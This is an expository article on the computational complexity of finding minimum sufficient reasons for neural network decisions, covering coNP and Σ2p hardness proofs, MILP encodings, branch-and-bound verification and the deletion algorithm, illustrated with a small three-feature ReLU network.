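# The complexity of computing minimum sufficient reasons for neural network decisions

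## What a sufficient reason is and how its cost is measured

In explainable machine learning, a sufficient reason for a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee the same output whatever values the remaining features take. If income and existing debt together are a sufficient reason for a bank model's rejection of a loan application, then no change to the applicant's age, address or profession would have led to a different decision. Many popular explanation methods estimate how much each feature mattered, without guaranteeing the estimate. A sufficient reason does provide a guarantee, but for a neural network, even confirming that a given set of features is sufficient can take a very long time. Finding the smallest such set appears to be harder still, in a sense that complexity theory makes exact.

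### Definitions

A classifier f takes n features and returns a class. The input x = (x1, …, xn) is the point whose classification someone wants explained. The guarantee must hold for every allowed input. In most of the complexity theory, the allowed inputs are all vectors of n zeros and ones, while in work on image classifiers they are often all points within a given distance of x.

A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the decision on x when, for every allowed input z,

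f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x).

The left-hand side is the output on a vector that takes its values from x for the features in S and from z for all the others. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) states the condition in this form for discrete or continuous features. A completion of S is an allowed input that agrees with x on S, and a counterexample is a completion whose output differs from f(x). So S is a sufficient reason exactly when it has no counterexample.

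Adding a feature to S only removes completions, so it never creates a counterexample, and every superset of a sufficient reason is also a sufficient reason. The set of all n features is always sufficient because its only completion is x itself, so it is useless as an explanation. The interesting sets are those with no unnecessary features, which can be defined precisely in two ways. A subset-minimal reason is a sufficient reason that stops being sufficient if any one of its features is removed. A minimum (or "cardinality-minimal") reason is a sufficient reason with the fewest features possible. Every minimum reason is subset-minimal, but the converse is false, as a very small network can show.

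### A network with three features

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which pass the input through a sequence of layers. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called its bias, and applies relu(z) = max(0, z). A final unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus bias is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) justify this hard threshold by noting that a trained classifier's decision depends only on its final sum, even if training used a smooth output function such as the sigmoid.

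Take three features and two hidden units:

h1 = relu(x1)

h2 = relu(x2 + x3 − 1)

output 1 when h1 + h2 − 1 ≥ 0, otherwise 0.

When every input is 0 or 1, h1 equals x1, and h2 is 1 only when x2 and x3 are both 1, so the network computes "x1 or (x2 and x3)". For the input x = (1,1,1), the output is 1. There are only eight sets of features, so one can check them all.

| Fixed features S | Completions | Sufficient? |
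|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | no: (0,0,0) gives 0 |
| {1} | 4 | yes, minimum |
| {2} | 4 | no: (0,1,0) gives 0 |
| {3} | 4 | no: (0,0,1) gives 0 |
| {1,2} | 2 | yes, but feature 2 is unnecessary |
| {1,3} | 2 | yes, but feature 3 is unnecessary |
| {2,3} | 2 | yes, subset-minimal |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | yes, but {1} or {2,3} would do |

The subset-minimal reasons are {1} and {2,3}, and only {1} is minimum. Dropping either feature from {2,3} allows a counterexample, so the set cannot be made smaller while remaining a sufficient reason. Removing features from {2,3} also cannot produce {1}, since the two sets share no features.

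Sufficient reasons can differ between inputs to the same network. For (0,1,0) the output is 0, and the only subset-minimal reason is {1,3}, because neither half of the formula can be true when x1 and x3 are both 0. Reasons also depend on which inputs are allowed, so a reason's size means little unless the allowed inputs are known. Suppose the features are real numbers and each must lie within 0.3 of its value in (1,1,1). Then h1 is at least 0.7 and h2 is at least 0.4, so their sum is at least 1.1, the output never changes, and the empty set is a sufficient reason.

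### Where the idea comes from

In *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions*, Quine (1952) looked for a routine that reduces a formula of propositional logic to its simplest equivalent. An implicant of a formula is a partial assignment of its variables that makes the formula true however the rest are set, and Quine defined a prime implicant as one that contains no shorter implicant. To test an implicant, he filled in the values it fixes and checked whether the formula was true for all values of the remaining variables, which is the test for a sufficient reason applied to a formula. For example, the formula "x1 or (x2 and x3)" has the prime implicants "x1" and "x2 and x3", which match the two subset-minimal reasons for (1,1,1). When a classifier outputs 0, the relevant prime implicants are those of the negated formula, and only the ones that agree with the input count.

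*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) defines a "PI-explanation" of a decision as a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be dropped. In its toy model of university admissions, an applicant has four yes/no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed and good grades. An applicant with all four is admitted, and this decision has three PI-explanations: work experience with good grades; work experience, first application and exam; and first application, exam and good grades. In a larger model, which predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes, the classification of one Republican had 30 PI-explanations, and the two shortest used nine votes each.

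The same paper also defines a "minimum-cardinality explanation", which is a complete input made from the original by switching off as many "on" features as possible without changing the decision. Despite its name, it is not a minimum sufficient reason. For the congressman it kept only three yes-votes, while the shortest PI-explanation had nine votes. It can be smaller because it shows only that one altered voting record gets the same decision, whereas a PI-explanation guarantees that decision for every record that contains its votes. The two notions agree on monotone classifiers, where switching a feature on can never turn a positive decision negative.

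Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same concept through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it, and applied it to neural networks. They encode the network as a set of constraints, treat the prediction as the observation and each feature's value as a hypothesis, and look for a small set of hypotheses that forces the prediction. Sufficient reasons are therefore also commonly called abductive explanations. The method requires only that the model can be written as constraints and that a solver can decide what those constraints entail.

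According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), the term "sufficient reason" came into use with Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). They define it as a prime implicant that agrees with the input, which makes it minimal. Barceló and colleagues dropped the minimality requirement, as did Bassan and colleagues, so {1,2} in the three-feature network is a sufficient reason under their definitions but not under Darwiche and Hirth's. The broader usage is more convenient for studying computation because it separates testing a set from shrinking it. Darwiche and Hirth also relate two well-known heuristics to the exact notion. LIME fits a simple model to sampled inputs near the original, and Anchor looks for features that keep the output the same with high probability. Both can be viewed as approximating sufficient reasons, but either can return a set that is too optimistic,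 like {2}, which leaves out a feature the guarantee needs, or too pessimistic, like {1,2}, which includes a feature it doesn't need.

### Why small reasons are wanted

Barceló and colleagues also measure a reason by its size. Their "minimum sufficient reason" query is to decide, given a model, an input and a number k, whether the model's decision on that input has a sufficient reason with at most k features. They prefer fewer features because smaller reasons are more informative. A reason is in effect a rule that covers all its completions, so each feature dropped doubles the number of binary inputs covered. In the three-feature network, {1} fixes the output on four of the eight possible inputs, {2,3} on two, and {1,2,3} only on the input whose output was already known.

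The other argument for small explanations is that people understand them more easily. Ignatiev and colleagues write that this is generally accepted for human decision makers, but they take it as a premise and do not test it in their experiments. Bassan and colleagues call the preference for smaller explanations a well-established principle. The premise is plausible, but the information argument does not depend on it. A longstanding complaint is that a guarantee over every allowed input is too strict and can force explanations to become large, which has led some researchers to require only that the output stay the same with some high probability.

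### Problems, algorithms and the class P

Quine noted that his problem was in one sense trivial, since one could test every simpler formula, but he wanted "a mechanical procedure which is short enough to be practical". Minimum reasons can also be found by testing every candidate, but this quickly becomes impractical. With n binary features there are 2^n candidate sets, and a set of s features has 2^(n−s) completions, so testing them all takes 3^n runs of the network. For three features this is 27, the total of the middle column of the table. For 30 features it is about 200 trillion, and for the 784 pixels of a standard handwritten-digit image the number has 375 digits.

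Complexity theory sorts problems by how the computation they require grows. A problem is a general question with a yes or no answer, and an instance is one particular case of it. For the query of Barceló and colleagues, an instance consists of a network, an input and a bound k. Its size is essentially the number of bits needed to write down all the weights and biases, which they assume to be rational numbers. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the instance's size. The class P contains the problems that such an algorithm can solve. Running a network on one input takes polynomial time, but trying 3^n combinations does not.

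### Certificates: NP and coNP

NP is the class of problems whose yes answers come with a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can verify. Deciding whether a given network outputs 1 on some 0/1 input is in NP, because any such input is a certificate that we can check by running the network. Many problems in NP have no known fast algorithm.

The class coNP contains the problems whose no answers have certificates. "Is S a sufficient reason?" is in coNP because a counterexample proves a no answer, as (0,1,0) does for the set {2}. A yes answer means that none of the exponentially many completions is a counterexample, and nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of that.

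### Reductions and completeness

Theorists show that a problem is hard by comparing it with other problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it is also in the class.

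One proof by Barceló and colleagues reduces Vertex Cover, an NP-complete problem, to finding the smallest change that alters a network's output. Vertex Cover asks whether a graph has k or fewer vertices that together touch every edge. Give each vertex a binary feature, and give each edge between vertices u and v a hidden unit relu(1 − xu − xv), which is 1 if both features are 0 and is 0 otherwise. Let the network output 1 when the negated sum of these units is at least 0, which happens exactly when every edge has an endpoint whose feature is 1. As long as the graph has an edge, the all-zero input gets output 0. Flipping at most k features of that input can turn the output to 1 exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices. (The original proof builds the network by a general translation from formulas, but a single hidden layer is enough here.) A fast algorithm for finding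 the smallest change would therefore solve Vertex Cover, and through it every problem in NP.

### Oracle calls and the second level

Some problems remain hard even with a solver for NP, and theorists describe their difficulty by counting oracle calls. An oracle call is one use of a solver for a hard problem, counted as a single step. An NP oracle also solves coNP problems. For example, an algorithm can determine whether S is a sufficient reason by using the oracle to check whether a counterexample exists, then reversing the answer.

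The class Σ2p (read "sigma-two-p") contains the problems that a nondeterministic polynomial-time algorithm can solve with access to an NP oracle. Equivalently, it contains the questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all responses, a condition holds?", where the choice and the response are short and the condition takes polynomial time to check. NP questions have only the "there is" part, and coNP questions have only the "for all" part. Σ2p is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes in which each level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for all".

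The minimum-reason question fits this form directly:

Is there a set S of at most k features such that, for all allowed inputs z, f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x)?

The choice is the feature set S, and the response is an input z. Each takes n bits to write down. Checking the condition means counting the features in S and running the network on x and on the mixed vector, which agrees with x on S and with z elsewhere. The answer is yes if some S within the size limit has no counterexample, meaning no z that changes the network's decision. An algorithm can therefore guess such an S, make one oracle call to ask whether a counterexample exists, and accept if none does.

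The problem is in Σ2p for any classifier that runs in polynomial time. It is Σ2p-complete for MLPs, but only NP-complete for decision trees and in P for linear models.

### Why the question has a bound in it

Although a user wants the smallest set itself, nothing important is lost by studying the yes/no question of whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists. An algorithm that quickly found a minimum reason would also answer this question for every k, by counting the features in that reason, so if the yes/no question is hard, the search is too. Conversely, a solver for the yes/no question can find the size of a minimum reason by binary search over k, which takes ten questions for 784 features.

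Finding the set itself requires a slightly more general question, which asks whether there is a sufficient reason of that size that avoids certain banned features. The procedure goes through the features in order and bans each one if the answer is still yes without it. The remaining features form a minimum reason. In the three-feature network, the minimum size is 1. Banning feature 1 would leave {2,3} as the only sufficient reason, which is too large, so feature 1 stays and features 2 and 3 are banned. The procedure needs at most n further questions, and the more general question is still in Σ2p.

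### What a hardness result means

P is contained in both NP and coNP, and both are contained in Σ2p. Most theorists believe that these inclusions are strict, but nobody has proved it, and every hardness claim about sufficient reasons rests on that belief. If P equalled NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P, and a polynomial-time algorithm could find minimum reasons for every MLP. If NP equalled coNP, Σ2p would equal NP. If NP and coNP differ, no polynomial-time procedure can translate the minimum-reason question for MLPs into a single question for an NP solver.

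The assumption that P ≠ NP was still unproven at the end of November 2026. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt by a group of AI agents to resolve P versus NP and notes that the question has been open since 1971. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, still treated a solution as hypothetical on 28 November. Anthropic and OpenAI have each proved a related conjecture, that VP differs from VNP, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Their result concerns circuits that only add and multiply, and does not settle the question for ordinary computation.

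Hardness also concerns the worst case. If the classes differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance, but an algorithm may still be fast on most instances, or on all the ones people care about. The three-feature network is an instance of a Σ2p-complete problem, yet 27 runs are enough to solve it. The networks in hardness proofs are built from graphs or formulas, like the one for Vertex Cover, rather than trained on data. Barceló and colleagues list this among the limitations of their results and suggest a finer analysis to identify which properties of a model make its decisions hard to explain in practice.

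## Checking whether a set of features is sufficient

Every method for finding a small sufficient reason repeats the sufficiency check, which decides whether a given set S of features has a counterexample. The answer depends on which inputs are allowed. Researchers let the free features, those outside S, take every possible value, only values close to those in x, or only values that produce realistic data.

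### Which alternative inputs count

Requiring the decision to hold for every value of the free features gives the strongest guarantee and needs no further parameter. It is also the hardest requirement to satisfy, because a single completion that changes the decision disqualifies S.

A ball of radius ε contains only the points where every feature lies within ε of its value in x. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes checking sufficiency over such a ball as more feasible than the unrestricted check. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) connects this check to local robustness, the property that no allowed change to an input alters the network's decision. S is sufficient over the ball exactly when the network is robust at x to all changes of at most ε in the free features. Existing programs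 that prove local robustness can therefore run the check unmodified. However, someone has to choose ε, and the guarantee does not cover inputs outside the ball.

The minimum reason for a decision can depend on the radius ε, as it does for the input (1,1,1) to the three-feature network with real-valued features. With no feature fixed, the lowest value of the final sum relu(x1) + relu(x2 + x3 − 1) − 1 is 1 − 3ε (for ε up to 1/2), so the empty set is sufficient for ε up to 1/3, including the 0.3 used earlier. With only feature 2 or only feature 3 fixed, the lowest value is 1 − 2ε, so {2} and {3} are sufficient up to ε = 1/2. Feature 1 alone is sufficient at any radius, so any single feature is a minimum reason for ε between 1/3 and 1/2. Beyond 1/2, the subset-minimal reasons are {1} and {2,3}, as they were for 0/1 features, and {1} is the minimum. The check also tends to be faster for a smaller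 ball, because most hidden units stay on one side of zero over a small enough region, and a network whose units all do so is linear there.

Neither version checks whether the completions are plausible. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) illustrates the problem with a classifier that separates images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Suppose S is a set of pixels from an image of a 0. If the pixels outside S can form part of a cat or an unrelated digit, the classifier may label one of those images "1", and S then fails the check, even though it might guarantee the right answer on every actual image of a 0 or a 1. The unrestricted check therefore adds pixels to the reason to rule out images that nobody would submit.

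Their remedy is to add a second classifier π, which outputs 1 on realistic inputs and 0 on the rest. S is then sufficient when, for every z,

if π(x on S, z elsewhere) = 1, then f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x).

If π always outputs 1, this is the unrestricted definition. Suppose inputs to the three-feature network always have x1 = x2. Then (0,1,0), the counterexample to {2}, is no longer allowed. Fixing x2 at 1 also fixes x1 at 1, so {2} becomes a sufficient reason for (1,1,1).

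In that example, {2} would also be a sufficient reason for a network that copied feature 1 and ignored feature 2, because the remedy makes sufficient reasons depend on correlations in the data as well as on the network's behaviour. The unrealistic completions are therefore worth keeping for someone who wants to know which features the network itself uses, or who worries about faulty sensors and deliberate manipulation.

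The detector π is itself a weak point. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that assuming one exists is far from trivial, since modelling the distribution of the data is often harder than the original classification task, and they suggest treating π as an approximation. If π wrongly rejects realistic inputs, S may pass the check and still have a counterexample in practice. S may also fail the check because of pictures like the cat if π wrongly accepts unrealistic inputs.

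### Two checks by hand

We return to the three-feature network with the input (1,1,1), where the free features can be 0 or 1. To check {1}, we fix x1 = 1. The first hidden unit is then 1, and the second is at least 0 because a ReLU unit is never negative, so the final sum is at least 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. This proves that the output is 1 on all four completions without running the network on any of them. The same argument holds when x2 and x3 range over all real numbers.

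To check {2}, we fix x2 = 1. The final sum becomes relu(x1) + relu(x3) − 1, which is −1 when x1 and x3 are both 0. So (0,1,0) is a counterexample, and running the network once confirms it.

### Building Boolean circuits from ReLU units

The unrestricted check is in coNP, because a counterexample certifies a no answer. To show that it is also coNP-hard, Barceló and colleagues first prove that an MLP can imitate any Boolean circuit, meaning any arrangement of NOT, AND and OR gates in which one gate's output may feed several others. When the incoming values are all 0 or 1, ReLU units compute the gates as follows:

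NOT a = relu(1 − a)

a1 AND … AND am = relu(a1 + … + am − (m − 1))

a1 OR … OR am = relu(1 − relu(1 − a1 − … − am))

The AND unit outputs 1 when all m values are 1. Otherwise its sum is at most 0, so it outputs 0. For OR, the inner unit outputs 1 only when every value is 0, and the outer unit negates it. (Barceló and colleagues build OR from separate NOT and AND units, which has the same effect but uses one more layer.) Every gate's output is again exactly 0 or 1, so no error builds up however many gates are chained.

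The translation from circuit to MLP must also handle wires that skip layers, because a unit in an MLP takes input only from the layer directly before it. A chain of units that compute relu(a) carries the value across the gap unchanged, because relu(a) = a when a is 0 or 1. The number of extra units is at most the number of wires times the number of layers. The final unit of an MLP applies a threshold, so it tests whether 2a − 1 ≥ 0, where a is the circuit's result. This is true for a = 1 and false for a = 0. The weights and biases are all small integers, and the whole translation takes polynomial time.

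### Why the check is coNP-complete

The tautology problem, deciding whether a Boolean formula is true under every assignment of its variables, is coNP-complete, and it reduces to checking sufficiency. Given a formula F, the reduction builds an MLP that computes F, with one feature per variable, and takes the all-zero vector as the input x. If F is false at x, F is not a tautology, and the reduction returns a fixed instance whose answer is no, such as the check of {2} above. Otherwise the network outputs 1 on x, and the reduction returns the instance that checks whether the empty set is a sufficient reason. With no features fixed, the completions are all the 0/1 vectors, so the answer is yes exactly when F is a tautology. A polynomial-time sufficiency check would therefore decide every problem in coNP in polynomial time.

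The check is coNP-hard even for MLPs with a single hidden layer, because the network in this proof needs only one. The tautology problem stays coNP-complete for formulas that are an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of variables and negated variables. Each hidden unit computes one term. For "x1 and not x2 and x3" it is relu(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1). In general, the unit adds the plain variables, subtracts the negated ones, and subtracts k − 1, where k is the number of plain variables. The threshold unit computes the OR by testing whether the hidden units sum to at least 1. The three-feature network is this construction for "x1 or (x2 and x3)". The check takes linear time for decision trees and for linear models, which have no hidden layer.

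### Real-valued features

When the features are real numbers, there are infinitely many completions, so it is not obvious that any procedure can settle the check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied the more general problem of deciding whether a network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and whose output satisfies others. Searching for a counterexample to S is a special case, in which the input constraints fix S and limit the free features, and the output constraint requires a different class. *Reluplex* argues that the general problem is NP-complete, which would put the sufficiency check in coNP. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof.

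To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues used a satisfying input as the certificate. A certificate must be short, but they did not show that there is a satisfying input whose numbers have only polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU units are active (their sum is at least 0) and which are inactive (their sum is at most 0). Given the list, each unit is linear, since an active unit equals its sum and an inactive one equals 0. Finding an input that fits the list is then a linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve. By the same argument, the whole problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, however many features there are.

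The gap in the hardness half concerns values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues reduced from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment satisfies a list of clauses, each an OR of three variables or negated variables. They needed to keep every feature close to 0 or 1, so they added units that compute relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. For example, x = 2ε gives 0. Sälzer and Lange replaced the expression with relu(1/2 − x) + relu(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the flaw slightly differently in an extended version of their paper.

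In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange strip the construction down to one hidden layer and one output. For a 3-SAT formula with n variables, their network computes a score

y = Σ (relu(1/2 − xi) + relu(xi − 1/2)) − Σ relu(1 − t),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses, and t adds up the values of a clause's three members, counting a negated variable as 1 − x. For features between 0 and 1, the first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every feature is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is zero, on such inputs, only when every clause holds. So y reaches n/2 exactly at the satisfying assignments and is lower everywhere else.

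This translates into a sufficiency check over a ball. Suppose the network outputs 1 when y − n/2 is at least 0, and every feature of x equals 1/2. The first sum is zero at x, so the output there is 0. The ball of radius 1/2 around x contains exactly the points whose features all lie between 0 and 1, so the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Restricting the allowed inputs to a ball therefore does not make the check easy in the worst case, even with a single hidden layer.

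Sälzer and Lange show that the general verification problem remains NP-hard even when every unit has at most two non-zero incoming weights, and even when all weights and biases come from three values (zero, one negative number and one positive number). Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that verification with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard for any region of allowed inputs that contains an open set, as every ball does.

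The check is easier when few features are free. With d free features and one hidden layer of m units, the points where units switch on or off cut the space of completions into at most roughly m^d pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. This gives a polynomial-time check for any fixed d, but the exponent grows with d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) indicates that this growth is unavoidable for deeper networks. Under the standard assumption that 3-SAT has no subexponential algorithm, any algorithm that decides whether a network with two or more hidden layers ever outputs anything other than zero needs an exponent that grows in proportion to d. This especially affects small explanations, since a small S leaves nearly all the features free.

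### The cost of insisting on realistic inputs

Amir and colleagues show that if either the classifier or the detector π is an MLP, queries of this kind are as hard as they are for MLPs alone, however simple the other model is. For the sufficiency check, let x be the all-ones vector, and let the classifier be a linear model that outputs 1 only on x, by testing whether the n features add up to at least n. Let the detector be an MLP that computes "not F" for some formula F that is true on x. The detector then rejects x, so every input it accepts is a counterexample to the empty set. The empty set is therefore sufficient exactly when F is a tautology, and the difficulty comes entirely from the detector. The jump is larger for the minimum-reason question, where adding an MLP as detector moves linear models from P to Σ2p-complete.

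Checking sufficiency is hard even when both the classifier and the detector are linear. Amir and colleagues pair two linear models to encode the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of positive integers add up to a target T. They do this for the problem of finding the smallest change that alters a decision, but the idea also works for the sufficiency check. Let the classifier output 1 when the chosen integers add up to at least T + 1, and let the detector accept when they add up to at least T. Let x be the choice of all the integers, and assume their total exceeds T. A counterexample to the empty set being sufficient is then a choice that the detector accepts and the classifier labels 0, so its integers must add up to exactly T. Without the detector, the check would take linear time.

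When the classifier f and the detector π are both MLPs, the complexity class does not change, because a single network g can combine them. This network outputs f(z) where π accepts z and f(x) everywhere else, so an ordinary check on g gives the same answer as the restricted check on f. Amir and colleagues prove that the two models can be combined in this way without a blow-up in size for MLPs and decision trees, but not for linear models unless P = NP.

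### Handing the check to a solver

Since the check is hard in general, practical work passes it to a solver that was built for hard problems. Ignatiev and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, in which the solver looks for values that satisfy a list of linear constraints and some of the variables must be whole numbers. They take their encoding of a network from Fischetti and Jo (2018). For one hidden unit with incoming values v1, …, vk, weights a1, …, ak and bias b, it reads:

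a1v1 + … + akvk + b = y − s

if z = 1 then y ≤ 0

if z = 0 then s ≤ 0

y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, z is 0 or 1

The variable y is the unit's output, s is the amount by which its sum falls below zero, and z is a switch. The first line writes the sum as y − s, where both numbers are non-negative. This alone doesn't determine y, since a sum of 2 could be 2 − 0 or 5 − 3, so the switch forces either y or s to be zero. If z = 1, the second line and y ≥ 0 force y = 0, so the sum equals −s, which is not positive, and the unit is inactive. If z = 0, the third line forces s = 0, so y equals the sum and the unit is active. In both cases, y = relu(sum).

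At the point (1,0,0), the second hidden unit of the three-feature network has the sum 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Setting z = 0 would require s = 0 and therefore y = −1, which violates y ≥ 0. So the solver must set z = 1, s = 1 and y = 0, the correct output.

Some solvers accept the two conditional lines directly. For the others, Katz and colleagues, and Sälzer and Lange, replace the conditions with y ≤ M(1 − z) and s ≤ Mz, where M is a large constant. M must be at least the largest absolute value that the unit's sum can take. In general, M is guaranteed to exist only if the allowed inputs are bounded, so this version works better for inputs in a ball, or features with a limited range, than for features that can be any real number. Ignatiev and colleagues preferred the conditional form because choosing a good M requires tight bounds on each unit's sum.

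To run a complete check, one writes these lines for every hidden unit, fixes the features in S at their values in x, limits the free features to their allowed values, and requires a different decision. With several classes, the decision differs when some other class gets a higher score. The normalisation that usually follows the last layer can be left out, because it never changes which score is highest. If the solver finds a solution, the feature values in it are a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, S is sufficient.

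### Branch and bound

The switches make the program hard to solve. A network with m hidden ReLU units has up to 2^m switch settings, and each setting leaves a linear program to solve. Katz and colleagues report that enumerating the cases with a general-purpose solver is practical only for very small networks. Dedicated verifiers, which prove a property of a network over a whole region of inputs or find a counterexample, are designed to avoid solving most of the cases.

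De Palma and colleagues describe the usual scheme, called branch and bound. The verifier first does a quick search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a lower bound on the margin, the amount by which the score of the original class exceeds the best score of any other class. If this bound is positive over all completions, no counterexample exists. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU unit that could be either active or inactive and splits the problem into one subproblem for each case. The unit is linear in each subproblem, which usually makes the bound tighter. The verifier repeats these steps on every subproblem whose bound is still not positive.

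A small network illustrates splitting. It has one free feature x between −1 and 1 and hidden units relu(x) and relu(−x), and it outputs 1 when the margin, 1.5 − relu(x) − relu(−x), is at least 0. The crudest bound treats the units separately. Each can be as large as 1, so the bound guarantees only that the margin is at least −0.5, which doesn't settle the output. Splitting on the first unit gives two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit is 0 and the margin is at least 0.5. If x is at most 0, the first unit is 0 and the margin is again at least 0.5. The output is therefore always 1. With many units, the number of cases can grow exponentially in the worst case, and verifiers differ mainly in how tight their bounds are and how they choose the next split. Some split the region of allowed inputs instead of the units, but De Palma and colleagues consider splitting units more effective when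 there are many features.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, postpones the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and lets some ReLU units temporarily have the wrong output. It corrects these units one at a time and splits on a unit only when the corrections keep failing. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats this as another form of branch and bound, since each split creates one subproblem for each state of the unit. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, developed for a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions. Among other properties, they proved that a network always gives the all-clear when the other aircraft is far enough away. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

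### Proved, counterexample or timeout

A verifier can give three answers. "Proved" means the bounds ruled out a counterexample in every subproblem, so S is sufficient. "Counterexample" comes with an allowed input that gets a different class, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. "Inconclusive" usually means the verifier reached its time limit. A complete verifier would always reach one of the first two answers given enough time, but De Palma and colleagues point out that the exponential worst case makes time limits routinely necessary on large networks. After a timeout, S may or may not be sufficient. In that case, a method that shrinks a reason one feature at a time usually keeps the feature it was trying to drop, so the reason it returns may be larger than necessary.

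## Finding a subset-minimal reason

An algorithm can find a subset-minimal reason with repeated sufficiency checks. It starts with every feature and goes through them one at a time, removing each feature if the remaining ones are still sufficient.

### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Let S be the set of all features, and choose an order in which to go through them.
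2. For the next feature i in the order, check whether S without i is sufficient.
3. If it is, remove i from S. If the check finds a counterexample, leave i in S.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn, then return S.

The procedure checks each of the n features once. One check per feature is enough because every superset of a sufficient reason is also sufficient (monotonicity), so a feature that had to stay early on cannot become unnecessary after others are removed.

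Let R be the set returned. R is sufficient because S is sufficient at the start and the procedure removes a feature only when the smaller set passes the check. Suppose that R without some feature i were also sufficient. When the procedure tested i, S contained all of R, and the check found a counterexample to S without i. But S without i contains R without i, so by monotonicity it has no counterexample, which is a contradiction. No subset of R that lacks several features is sufficient either, because adding back all but one of them would give a sufficient set that lacks only one feature of R, which we have just ruled out.

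The proof uses no property of neural networks and works for any fixed set of allowed inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, explain this for inputs within a distance ε of x. The deletion algorithm can then use any tool that reliably finds adversarial examples, which are nearby inputs that the network classifies differently. If the tool misses a counterexample, the algorithm may drop a feature that the guarantee needs and return a set that is not sufficient. A false alarm does less harm because, like a timeout, it only makes the algorithm keep a feature it could have dropped.

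With more than two classes, one check can take several solver calls, because any other class might score higher than the original one. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests the other classes in descending order of their scores on x. The runner-up is the class most likely to score higher than the original, so a check that fails usually does so on the first call.

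### The result depends on the order

On the three-feature network, which computes "x1 or (x2 and x3)", the algorithm returns different reasons for the input (1,1,1) depending on which feature it checks first.

| Order | First check | Second check | Third check | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | {2,3} is sufficient: drop 1 | {3} fails on (0,0,1): keep 2 | {2} fails on (0,1,0): keep 3 | {2,3} |
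| 2, 3, 1 | {1,3} is sufficient: drop 2 | {1} is sufficient: drop 3 | the empty set fails on (0,0,0): keep 1 | {1} |

Of the six possible orders, the two that start with feature 1 lead to {2,3}, and the other four lead to {1}.

Checking the features outside a subset-minimal reason R first always produces R. Each of those features can be removed because the remaining set still contains R, and after that no feature of R can be removed. A minimum reason is also subset-minimal, so some order produces one. The difficulty is finding such an order among the n! possible ones without already knowing the reason.

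The order makes no difference when a decision has only one subset-minimal reason, which is then also the minimum. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three real-valued features, where the classifier outputs 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3. At the input (1,1,1), changing any single feature far enough changes the output, so the only sufficient reason is {1,2,3}. If the total change across the three features is limited to 1, feature 1 alone is sufficient, because 4x1 stays at 4 and x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3. Feature 1 also belongs to every sufficient reason, since lowering x1 to 0 changes the output. {1} is therefore the only subset-minimal reason, and the algorithm returns it in any order.

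### How much larger than the minimum

A subset-minimal reason can have n − 1 features when the minimum has one. To see this, extend the three-feature network to n features:

h1 = relu(x1)

h2 = relu(x2 + … + xn − (n − 2))

output 1 when h1 + h2 − 1 ≥ 0, otherwise 0.

On 0/1 inputs, this computes "x1 or (x2 and … and xn)". For the all-ones input, the subset-minimal reasons are {1} and {2, …, n}. With 784 features, the algorithm may return 783 when one is enough. No larger gap is possible, because the full set of n features is subset-minimal only if no smaller set is sufficient, in which case it is also the minimum.

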